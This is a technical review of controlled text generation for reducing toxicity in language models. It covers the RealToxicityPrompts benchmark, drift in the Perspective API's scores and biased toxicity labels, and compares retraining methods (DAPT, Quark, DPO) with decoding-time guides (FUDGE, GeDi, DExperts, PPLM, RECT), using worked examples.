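# Controlling language-model text for safety and non-toxicity when the subject of control changes

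## Controlling what a language model writes, and measuring toxicity

Controlled text generation is the branch of natural language processing that tries to make a language model's output have or lack a chosen property while keeping the text fluent and varied. This property is the *subject* of control (many papers use "attribute" or "aspect"). It can be a sentiment, a topic or a persona, but much of the research concerns toxicity, such as insults, threats and slurs. Language models learn toxic language from the web text in their training data. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five models non-toxic openings of ordinary sentences. For roughly half of those openings, each model wrote something toxic at least once in 25 attempts.

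Developers can control what a language model writes by retraining it, or by leaving it unchanged and adjusting its word choices as it writes. Most methods of the second kind rely on a separately trained model for each subject. Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation*, call these methods static because a changed subject needs new training, and controlling several subjects at once can soon become impractical. These limits may be avoidable, depending on what a method must relearn when the subject changes.

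### Sampling with a condition

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Most systems discard the least likely tokens before drawing. Nucleus sampling at 0.9, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens that together account for 90% of the probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives p(text), the probability that the model writes the whole passage.

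Controlling a subject means sampling from p(text | subject), which is the model's original distribution over texts, reweighted by how well each text satisfies the subject. For an unwanted subject such as insults, satisfying it means that the finished text contains none. Sampling from this distribution requires more than avoiding insults. A model that answered every prompt with the same bland sentence would never insult anyone, but its outputs would be distributed very differently from p(text | subject).

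Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, use Bayes' rule to write the condition one token at a time:

p(next token | text so far, subject) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × p(subject | text so far, next token)

The sign ∝ means that the products still need rescaling to add up to one. The base model, the model under control, already computes p(next token | text so far) at every step. The other factor, the *expected attribute probability*, is the probability that the finished text satisfies the subject, averaged over everything the model might go on to write.

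*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) includes an opening that shows why the finished text matters: "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Suppose that only two tokens can come next, "her" with probability 0.7 and "his" with probability 0.3. Suppose also that 40% of the texts that continue from "her" end without violence, compared with 95% of those that continue from "his" (as in "his coat"). These numbers are invented. Multiplying each token's probability by its share of nonviolent endings gives 0.28 for "her" and 0.285 for "his", so after rescaling the two are about equally likely. The word "her" is harmless in itself, but it loses probability because the text that follows it tends to be violent more often.

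Getting those percentages is the hard part. Written out, the factor is a sum:

p(subject | text so far, next token) = Σ over all continuations of p(subject | finished text) × p(continuation | text so far, next token)

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model on which most of these methods were first tried, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token continuation can take about 10^94 forms. The sum over these continuations has to be redone for every candidate token at every step. Sampling a few continuations gives an estimate, but sampling is slow, and the estimate is noisy when the subject is rare.

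In the sum, only p(subject | finished text), a classifier that judges complete texts, depends on the subject. The model's distribution over continuations is the same whether the subject is insults or threats. A method that learns the whole sum together has to relearn it for each new subject, while a method that keeps the two parts separate might, in principle, only need a new classifier.

### Seven scores, and how a subject changes

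For toxicity, that classifier has usually been Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. It takes a short text and returns scores between 0 and 1. Cao and colleagues use seven of these scores as subjects: toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit. They count a sentence as having a subject when its score for that subject is above 0.5. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity is a single sentence. It covers comments that are impolite, show a lack of respect or are "unreasonable", and that would probably drive others out of the conversation. The other definitions are also one sentence long. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) complain that Jigsaw never explained how the categories relate to each other or whether they cover everything. The seven subjects are therefore convenient,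 but there is little reason to treat them as separate.

It is also unclear what a score of 0.7 means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as a probability of toxicity because Jigsaw calibrated the scores. Hartmann and colleagues object that the calibration assumed an even mix of toxic and harmless text, which no real corpus resembles.

The subject of control can change in several ways. Cao and colleagues consider the addition of a new category, as when a service already avoids insults and threats and its operator decides that it must also avoid encouragement of self-harm. A category can also keep its name while its boundary moves, as happened with Perspective's toxicity score. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that a harmless sentence opening about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, scored 0.87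 in 2020 and 0.01 in 2023. The audience can change too. Swearing that suits a crime novelist's writing assistant is out of place in a homework helper for ten-year-olds, and a slur has a different meaning when members of the group it targets use it among themselves. Perspective receives no information about the speaker or audience, so it gives the same words the same score in each setting.

These cases place different requirements on a method. Adding a category requires training one more classifier and keeping the old ones, while moving a boundary requires replacing the existing classifier. The audience can change from one conversation to the next, which leaves no time for any training.

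### The RealToxicityPrompts test

Most detoxification papers report results on a test that Gehman and colleagues built from 100,000 sentences in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic text is fairly rare online, so they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and kept the first half as a prompt, about 12 tokens long on average. By Perspective's scores at the time, 21,744 prompts were toxic and 77,272 were not.

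The model under test writes 25 continuations of each prompt, usually up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over the prompts. It measures the worst case, so one highly toxic continuation gives a prompt a high score even if the other 24 are harmless. It also rises with the number of continuations. With no prompt, GPT-2 reached 0.44 over 25 generations and 0.65 over 100. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or higher.

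A model that wrote nothing would score perfectly on both measures, so papers also measure text quality, mostly as Liu and colleagues did. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model, GPT-2 XL, predicts the output; a perplexity of 25 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity normally means more fluent text, but repetitive text is also easy to predict. Papers therefore also report distinct n-grams, the number of different two-token or three-token sequences across a prompt's continuations, divided by length. When perplexity falls well below the base model's and diversity also falls, Weng and colleagues take this as a sign of repetitive text rather than better writing.

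RealToxicityPrompts compared the Perspective API's toxicity judgments with those of three of the paper's authors. On 100 web documents, their judgments matched the API's 88% of the time, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 passages generated by GPT-2, they matched 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.65. The samples are small, but they suggest that the API is less reliable on machine-written text, which is what it scores in the RealToxicityPrompts test.

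### Why scores from different papers do not line up

GPT-2's weights have not changed since 2019, so the unmodified model should give about the same result in every paper.

| Tested by | Unmodified model | Prompts | Expected maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues, 2020 | GPT-2 Small | toxic | 0.75 |
| Gehman and colleagues, 2020 | GPT-2 Small | non-toxic | 0.51 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | GPT-2 Large | 10,000 non-toxic | 0.527 |
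| Cao and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 Large | 10,000 toxic | 0.66 |
| Weng and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-2 Large | 10,000 non-toxic | 0.385 |

Some of the spread comes from the prompts. Liu and colleagues wanted to know what happens to a user who gets harmful text unexpectedly, so they chose non-toxic prompts. Their selection became the standard. Cao and colleagues chose toxic prompts so that all seven kinds of harm would appear in the test.

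Prompts cannot explain the drop from 0.527 to 0.385, because Weng and colleagues used the same model, prompt set and sampling rule as Liu and colleagues had four years earlier. Changes in the API are the most likely cause, although this is an inference that Weng and colleagues do not establish. Their results table lists the new 0.385 alongside figures carried over from 2021 for two older methods, 0.520 for PPLM (which adjusts the model's internal states during generation) and 0.428 for DAPT (further training on non-toxic text). Both methods therefore appear to make GPT-2 more toxic, even though both scored below the unmodified model in the 2021 paper.

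Cao and colleagues noticed that their baselines scored lower than in earlier papers and retested all of them. They say only that they "believe" an API update was responsible. Pozzobon and colleagues had more direct evidence. When they rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. (They report this as a 49% reduction, but it is 46% by these counts.) Only 232 prompts had changed from non-toxic to toxic.

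The drop in scores was uneven, which makes it harder to correct for. Threat scores shifted about twice as far as profanity scores, so a paper that covers several subjects is affected differently on each. The shift also varied by method. After rescoring, DAPT compared better with other methods than it had when published, and UDDIA, a 2022 method, compared worse. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd on HELM's main toxicity measure. Even before rescoring, HELM's scores were not comparable with results from the standard protocol, because HELM generates five continuations per prompt instead of 25.

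They advise rescoring every text in a comparison at the same time, publishing the generated texts with the scoring date, and treating old scores as unusable if the texts were never released. Perspective never let users call an earlier version, so rescoring everything with the current one was the only way to get a common scale.

That remedy will soon be unavailable because Perspective is shutting down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues, who found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. These scores preserve a reference point for old texts, but nobody will be able to use Perspective to score a new method's output after the shutdown.

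The replacements have similar weaknesses. Detoxify, the most used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so inherits its notion of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service may change its underlying model while keeping the same name. Newer "guard" models such as Llama Guard take the definition as a written policy, which makes them much easier to adapt to a new subject, but scores from two papers with differently worded policies then measure different things.

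### Disagreement over what is toxic

A stable classifier would not solve the problem, because people disagree about the labels it learns from. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude *and* likely to make people leave, but told annotators that either was enough. They also doubt that toxic comments make people leave, citing a 2025 experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there.

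The disagreement affects detoxified models. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification techniques to GPT-2 Medium and then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. The tweets included matched versions in African-American English and what they call White-Aligned English, plus a set that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Under PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on the White-Aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on the identity mentions. GeDi steers the model with a smaller one, and as its control grew stronger, perplexity on African-American English rose from about three times the White-Aligned figure to almost 400 times. Crowdworkers who compared continuations also found them lower in quality after prompts in African-American English, especially in how well they stayed on topic.

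Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the damage probably comes from training on news-site comments and testing on tweets, but they mainly blame the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect mistake it for toxicity, and because abuse often targets minorities, the names of those groups appear disproportionately in toxic examples. All four techniques learned from the same labelled comments, so Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to biased labels in general rather than to any one technique. Pozzobon and colleagues cite Welbl and colleagues (2021) for the related point that automatic scorers rate text from minority communities as more toxic.

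Later studies, collected by Hartmann and colleagues, found errors in other languages and in both directions. In one, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. In others, it flagged replies *against* hate speech or missed hate that used no obvious slurs. Hartmann and colleagues add the fair caution that Jigsaw published far more about Perspective than its competitors did about their own systems, so Perspective's failures are unusually easy to find.

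Some of the retraining that made scores incomparable between papers may have improved the API. Many of the prompts whose rating changed from toxic to non-toxic contained words like "black" and "white", or foreign names like that of the football club. Freezing the API would have kept the scores comparable, but it would also have preserved these false alarms.

The test is unlikely to catch such errors, because the same service often supplies both the training labels and the test scores. Cao and colleagues and Weng and colleagues both trained their toxicity classifiers on Perspective scores and then evaluated with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues count DExperts as another case, although its steering models learned from human labels in a Jigsaw dataset. If Perspective wrongly marks a dialect as toxic, a model that has learned to avoid the dialect gets a better score.

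## Training the language model itself to avoid a subject

The most direct way to control a subject is to change the language model's weights until its next-token probabilities favour acceptable text. The program then samples as before, without a second model or a separate estimate of how the text will continue. In effect, training computes the sum over continuations in advance and stores the result in the weights, but only for the subject used in training.

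*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) divides these methods into those that change the training data and those that change the training objective.

### Further training on filtered text

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) changes only the data. A developer scores a large corpus with a classifier, keeps the best-scoring part and continues ordinary next-token training on it. Liu and colleagues followed a recipe from Gehman and colleagues. They trained GPT-2 Large on the 2% of OpenWebText documents that Perspective rated least toxic, about 150,000 in all, or 63 million tokens. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.527 to 0.428, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to 36%, while perplexity rose from 25 to 31.

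*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) reports a similar gain on harder prompts, for which GPT-2 wrote toxic text almost 40% of the time. Further training on the least toxic documents reduced that probability by 27% at best.

The effect is probably modest because training on clean text raises the probability of the sentences in the corpus and makes insults less likely only as a side effect. The choice of corpus matters too. Liu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and expected maximum toxicity fell only to 0.485.

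Removing toxic text from the model's original training data may even be counterproductive. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding text from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for abuse, to the pretraining corpus made later detoxification work better, including detoxification by further training. The paper suggests this is because the model forms a fuller internal representation of toxicity, which later methods can suppress more cleanly.

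DAPT requires scoring and filtering the corpus again for each new subject, then repeating the training. With two subjects, a document has to pass both filters, so less text remains to train on.

### Control codes

A model can also learn many kinds of text at once, each with its own label. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model from scratch on 140 GB of text. Each training sequence began with a control code that indicated its source, such as Wikipedia, Reviews or Horror. The model learned to predict each token from the code and the preceding tokens, so it learned p(text | code). Given the opening "A knife", it wrote a horror scene after the code Horror and a satisfied customer's comment after Reviews.

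Switching between existing codes takes no training, but adding one does, because the model learns what a code means from the text that follows it in training. If a code never appeared in training, the model has not learned p(text | code) and cannot connect the code with its intended subject. *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) describes such models as "restricted to the codes in the dataset". This limit affected the evaluation in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which introduced PPLM. The evaluation used seven topics, but CTRL's roughly 50 codes covered only five of them, with none for the military or space. To add a code for "no threats", a developer would have to label text for threats and train the model on it.

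However, Keskar and colleagues also used web addresses as codes, and CTRL could often interpret addresses it had never seen. When they invented CNN addresses about a US president meeting the British prime minister, the model wrote about George W. Bush if the address contained the year 2007, Obama for 2014 and Trump for 2018. They also combined the Diet code with a translation format and got matching English and German sentences about losing weight. CTRL can therefore handle some new combinations, provided it has seen the parts before.

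### Training on a reward

DAPT and CTRL never penalise a toxic sentence directly. Reinforcement learning can, by using a *reward* r(y), a number that says how good a finished text y is. For detoxification, the reward might be Perspective's toxicity score subtracted from one. The usual objective is to choose the model π that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π_base is the original model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution over texts is from the original model's. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises this difference. Without the KL term, a model could maximise its reward by always writing the same high-scoring sentence.

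Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known solution to this problem. For a given prompt, the best possible model is

π*(y) = π_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π*.

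This solution is closely related to conditional sampling. If the reward is the logarithm of p(subject | finished text) and β is 1, then π* is exactly p(text | subject). A smaller β enforces the subject more strictly.

The formula also shows why the trained model fits only one reward. In an invented example, a prompt has three possible continuations: a harmless remark, an insult and a threat. If the reward is −1 for unwanted text and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of unwanted text by about 0.135 before rescaling.

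| What the reward penalises | Harmless | Insult | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Insults | 81% | 5.5% | 13.5% |
| Threats | 65.7% | 32.8% | 1.5% |
| Both | 91.7% | 6.2% | 2.1% |

Each reward has a different optimum, so each row after the first needs its own training. The model trained only against insults produces threats more often than the base model, because the training shifts probability from insults to other text, including threats.

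### PPO, Quark and DPO

The formula describes the target, but nobody can compute Z by listing every possible text. Training methods differ in how they approach the optimum.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. The language model writes texts, a classifier scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model's weights to make texts that scored better than expected more likely. Predicting the expected score usually requires another model, which can double the number of parameters to train.

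*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) avoids the additional model by sorting texts by toxicity. GPT-2 Large writes continuations, Perspective scores them, and the program divides them by score into five equal groups. It puts a special token for the group in front of each text and trains the model to predict the text from that token, with a penalty for drifting from the base model. The model then writes new texts after the token for the least toxic group, and the cycle repeats. Users put the same token in front of their prompts. These tokens work much like CTRL's codes, except that they stand for levels of a reward. Quark's penalty differs slightly in form from the one above, so the formula for π* fits Quark only loosely, but Quark's training is just as specific to one reward.

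Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for π* to express the reward in terms of the two models:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_base(y)) + β log Z

Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. The method can then learn directly from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured relative to the base model's.

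In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to reduce toxicity in GPT-2 Medium. They created 24,576 pairs of continuations for Wikipedia sentences, with GPT-2's own continuation preferred and a deliberately toxic one rejected. The model stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs, by which point its toxicity score on 1,199 especially difficult prompts had fallen from 0.453 to 0.208, with little change in perplexity.

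### Removing or weakening a subject later

Suppose a developer has trained a model with one reward for avoiding insults and another, r_threat, for avoiding threats, and a crime novelist now needs the model to write threats. By the formula, the developer would have to divide the model's distribution by exp(r_threat/β) and rescale it. But comparing the trained model with the base model gives only the sum of the two rewards, up to a constant for each prompt. A developer who used PPO may still have the two reward classifiers. With DPO, there may never have been two separate rewards, since the annotators may only have marked which answer was better overall. The straightforward solution is to return to the base model and train it again without r_threat.

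Adding a subject is somewhat easier. If the developer treats the trained model as the new base and trains it with an additional reward, the two rewards add in the exponent. This still takes another training run, and the result is exact only if both runs reach their optimum.

One can halve the strength of control by taking the geometric mean of the base and trained models' probabilities for each text and rescaling. Averaging the two models' logits at every token approximates this, but both models then have to run at the same time, which loses the main advantage of retraining.

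Quark lets a user adjust toxicity to a limited extent by choosing the token for a more toxic group. But Lu and colleagues found that toxicity fell in every group as training went on, so even the token for the most toxic group does not restore the original model's behavior. The tokens also adjust only the reward used in training, and Lu and colleagues leave control of several rewards at once to future work.

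Editing the weights directly looks no easier. Lee and colleagues found that DPO made tiny changes across the model's layers, which bypassed its ability to write toxic text but did not remove it. If training against several subjects works the same way, a developer may not be able to identify a part of the network to remove that would allow threats while still preventing insults.

### How much toxicity falls

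Weng and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-2 Large. They list an expected maximum toxicity of 0.385 for the unmodified model, 0.428 for DAPT, 0.218 for PPO, 0.196 for Quark and 0.180 for DPO. Except for DPO, the trained models' scores come from papers of 2021 and 2022, when the unmodified model still scored 0.527, so it is fairer to compare each method with the baseline from its own time:

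| Method | Unmodified model | After training | Reduction | Distinct two-token sequences, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPT | 0.527 | 0.428 | 19% | 0.85, 0.84 |
| PPO | 0.527 | 0.218 | 59% | 0.85, 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.527 | 0.196 | 63% | 0.85, 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.385 | 0.180 | 53% | 0.87, 0.76 |

DPO has the lowest score but not the largest percentage reduction. Even the percentage reductions are rough, because Perspective's changes did not affect all texts equally. The gap between DAPT and the other three methods is too large for this uneven effect to explain.

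Human ratings showed a smaller gap than Perspective's scores did. Lu and colleagues asked people to compare continuations from Quark with those from other models. People rated Quark's text less toxic than unmodified GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Quark and DAPT tied at 12% each, although their Perspective scores are far apart. On story openings, though, Quark beat DAPT by 16% to 10%. Quark was trained with Perspective's scores as its reward, so some of its lead on those scores may come from learning to avoid what Perspective rates as toxic.

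### Loss of variety

Retrained models tend to write less varied text. The clearest evidence comes from Weng and colleagues, who found that entropy fell from 52.1 for GPT-2 Large to 39.5 after DPO. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over more continuations. Because entropy is logarithmic, this drop means the effective number of continuations shrank by a factor of at least several thousand.

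Removing toxic text cannot account for such a large drop in entropy. Only about a quarter of the prompts led the unmodified model to write at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, and a decoding method in the same paper reached similar toxicity with no loss of entropy. The training pairs may be partly responsible. Lee and colleagues produced their preferred answers by always choosing GPT-2's most likely next token, so those answers were highly predictable as well as non-toxic. Weng and colleagues adapted Lee and colleagues' code. If they kept that way of making pairs, DPO would have rewarded predictability too.

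The evidence that PPO and Quark make text repetitive is weaker than Weng and colleagues suggest. They mark the methods' low perplexities, 14.3 and 12.5, as a likely sign of repetition because they measured 25.6 for unmodified GPT-2. But the figures for PPO and Quark come from Lu and colleagues, who measured 11.3 for the unmodified model, so both methods raised perplexity slightly. The fall in distinct two-token sequences from 0.85 to 0.80 is a real but small loss of variety.

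The loss of diversity can become much larger if training concentrates on the highest rewards. When Lu and colleagues trained Quark on only the highest-reward group of the five, expected maximum toxicity on their validation prompts fell from 0.194 to 0.115, but the distinct-sequence score dropped to 0.43.

All of these results come from small, old models. GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters, and Google's Gemma-2B, on which Weng and colleagues' 2025 paper also tests DPO, has about two billion. There, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.359 to 0.222, and the distinct-sequence score fell from 0.86 to 0.74. But average diversity, as rated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on a five-point scale, fell only from 2.93 to 2.86, so the loss of variety may be less noticeable than one would expect from the distinct-sequence score. Developers have trained far larger models on rewards, including one with 175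 billion parameters that Lu and colleagues mention, but that work was about following human preferences in general. It doesn't show how much variety a large model would lose when trained against toxicity alone.

### When retraining makes sense

There is a strong case for retraining when the subject stays fixed. The developer retrains the model once, and generating each token afterwards takes the same compute as it did with the base model. The control also carries over to unfamiliar material. Quark reduced expected maximum toxicity from 0.572 to 0.193 on story openings, which were not in its training data. An operator who wants the same ban on threats in every conversation loses little by building it into the weights. But if the rules differ between a novelist and a ten-year-old, the operator must either train a separate model for each or apply the control from outside the model.

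## Steering each token with a separately trained guide

A developer can control a model from outside by training a second model, the *guide*, only on the subject of control. At each step, the guide changes the base model's next-token probabilities before the program draws a token. Switching the guide off restores the original model exactly.

Kim and Cho (2023), in *GTA*, write the general rule as

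new probability of a token ∝ base probability × d(subject | text so far, token)

where d is the guide's estimate for the text with that token added. This is Bayes' rule with d in place of the expected attribute probability, so the guide has to approximate the sum over all continuations.

### Classifying unfinished text

FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses a classifier trained on unfinished text. Training cuts each labelled comment after the first word, the second word and so on, and gives each resulting opening the label of the whole comment. Some comments that open with "You are such a" become insults, and others become compliments. The classifier minimizes its error by predicting the share that become insults, so it learns to forecast without generating any continuations. As the base model writes, the program adds each likely next token to the text, runs the classifier, and multiplies the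 token's probability by the predicted chance that the finished text will be acceptable.

The classifier's forecast reflects how its training texts tend to continue, which may differ from how the base model would continue. If online commenters follow "You are such a" with an insult 60% of the time and the base model does so 20% of the time, a classifier trained on the comments will forecast 60%. Training the classifier on the base model's own continuations avoids this mismatch.

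GeDi gets its forecast from a small language model with control codes like CTRL's, one for toxic text and one for non-toxic text. The guide computes how likely the text would be under each code. If the two kinds of text are equally common, Bayes' rule then gives

p(non-toxic | text) = p(text | non-toxic) / (p(text | non-toxic) + p(text | toxic))

A language model computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary at once, so running the guide twice, once per code, scores every candidate token. FUDGE, by contrast, has to classify each candidate separately.

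GeDi also raises the result to a power ω to strengthen control. Kim and Cho used values of 15 and 30, which magnify small differences. In an invented example, the guide gives a sentence a 50% chance of being non-toxic if the next word is "cold" and 40% if it is "bad". With ω at 30, the probability of "bad" relative to "cold" falls by almost 99.9%.

### Experts and anti-experts

DExperts compares two language models instead of classifying the text. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. They fine-tuned another, the expert, on comments that no annotator had marked. All three models compute logits for the next token, and the program combines them:

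new logits = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z comes from the base model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert. The number α sets the strength of control, and Liu and colleagues used 2. Since adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, the same rule can take the form

new probability ∝ base probability × (expert's probability / anti-expert's probability)^α

Take the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" again, this time with three possible next tokens and invented logits:

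| Token | Base z | Expert z⁺ | Anti-expert z⁻ | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 62.9% | 10.0% |
| his | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 23.1% | 73.6% |
| the | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 14.0% | 16.4% |

For "her", the new logit is 2.0 + 2 × (1.0 − 2.0) = 0. Softmax raises e to the power of each new logit, which gives 1, 7.39 and 1.65, and divides each by their sum, 10.04. The expert and anti-expert give "the" the same logit, so its new logit is unchanged. Its probability still rises a little, because the probability of "her" falls by more than the probability of "his" rises.

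Before combining the logits, the program removes every token outside the base model's nucleus. Without this step, an absurd token could get a high probability just because the anti-expert gave it an even lower probability than the expert did.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on their 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The scores predate the changes in Perspective, so they are comparable only with one another:

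| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct three-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25 | 0.85 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | 0.520 | 51.8% | 33 | 0.86 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small guides | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32 | 0.84 |

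The contrast between the two guides seems to matter more than how well either one generates text. The expert alone reduced toxicity only slightly. Guides made from GPT-2 Small steered as well as those made from GPT-2 Large, though the text was less fluent. Using only the anti-expert, with the base model as the expert, reduced toxicity nearly as much as using both guides, but the text became more repetitive. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a model of toxic comments and a general web-text model differ in too many ways besides toxicity.

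The difference in toxicity was smaller in human ratings than in Perspective scores. Raters judged DExperts less toxic than unmodified GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic, and they found the two equally fluent.

DExperts also needed little data. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the expert and anti-expert on 40,960 tokens each. The anti-expert's share was about 650 toxic comments, less than 0.4% of the full toxic set. After about three minutes of training on one graphics processor, toxicity still fell close to GeDi's level. A new subject might therefore need only a few hundred examples and a short training run, far less than retraining the base model. Toxicity may be an unusually easy case, though, because GPT-2's web training data already contained plenty of it.

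### Gradient steps on hidden states

PPLM changes the language model's *hidden states*, the long lists of numbers that represent the text and from which the last layer computes the logits. It attaches a small classifier to these numbers. At each step, it calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the hidden states would most increase the classifier's probability for the desired subject. It then moves the hidden states a short way in that direction and computes new logits from them. A second gradient keeps the text fluent.

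This procedure needs access to the base model's internals, which an API that returns only probabilities doesn't provide. DExperts can work with such an API. Liu and colleagues used it on Ada, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293, even though they could see only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The classifier in PPLM also depends on the size of the hidden states, so they had to retrain it for GPT-2 Large.

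### Damage to harmless text

A guide changes probabilities even when the base model would have written something harmless. Kim and Cho measured the effects on GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned to write restaurant reviews, news and tweets that express a given emotion. The share of toxic tweets fell from 3.8% to about 1% with PPLM and below 0.1% with GeDi and DExperts. The share expressing the requested emotion also fell, from 63% to 47% with PPLM, 56% with GeDi and 52% with DExperts. An automatic grammar score dropped from 88 to 46 with PPLM and 28 with DExperts, but rose slightly with GeDi.

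Kim and Cho blame the training labels. An annotator labels a whole comment as toxic, so the guide learns to treat every word in it as evidence of toxicity. The guide then lowers the probability of "bad" as well as "stupid", which makes an angry tweet harder to write.

The collapse in grammar is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that DExperts produced fluent text, especially since Kim and Cho used a weaker setting, with α no higher than 1. The guides may have been a poor match for the base model, which was trained to write tweets, reviews and news, while the published expert and anti-expert were trained only on online comments.

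The proposed remedy is a gate that applies the guide only if a toxicity classifier gives the text, including the candidate token, a toxicity probability above a threshold. But the classifier scores only the text written so far. "He grabbed her" contains nothing toxic yet, so the program would probably not apply the guide when a forecast is most useful.

### Rectification: capping the probability of a bad ending

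*Rectification*, or RECT, is an earlier method from the researchers who later developed SF-Gen. It borrows the idea of a dead end from reinforcement learning. The text so far is a *state* s, the next token is an *action* a, and the language model is a *policy* that chooses action a with probability π(a|s). Some finished texts are undesired endings. A *β-dead-end* is a state from which the text will reach an undesired ending with probability at least β, even if it continues as well as possible.

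RECT is meant to make a model avoid dead ends in proportion to their danger. If a token leads to a β-dead-end, where the probability of a toxic ending is at least β, the token's own probability should be at most 1 − β. For example, a token that makes a toxic ending at least 90% likely should have a probability of at most 10%.

Nobody can list all the dead ends in a language, so RECT learns a *value function* instead. The reward is −1 when a text reaches an undesired ending and 0 at every other step. A text's total reward is therefore −1 or 0, and the expected total after choosing token a is

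Q(s,a) = −(probability of an undesired ending)

That makes 1 + Q(s,a) the probability of an acceptable ending, and RECT uses it as a cap:

π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q(s,a)

This is enough because, if a token leads to a β-dead-end, even the best continuation ends badly with probability at least β. Q is then at most −β, so the cap is at most 1 − β, as required. The same cap works for every β, so a developer doesn't have to choose one. The argument also holds if Q describes how the model usually continues instead of the best possible continuation. The usual continuation can't be safer than the best one, so the cap is at least as strict.

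In the two-token version of the "grabbed" example, with base probabilities of 0.7 for "her" and 0.3 for "his", RECT caps each word's probability at its share of nonviolent endings, which is 0.4 for "her" and 0.95 for "his". It therefore lowers "her" to 0.4 and gives the remaining probability to "his". Rescaling 0.4 and 0.3 to add up to one would instead put "her" back at 0.57, above its cap. The overall chance of a nonviolent ending rises from 56.5% to 73%. If the base probability of "her" had been 0.3, RECT would have changed nothing, whereas FUDGE, which multiplies by the forecast and rescales, would have cut it to 0.15.

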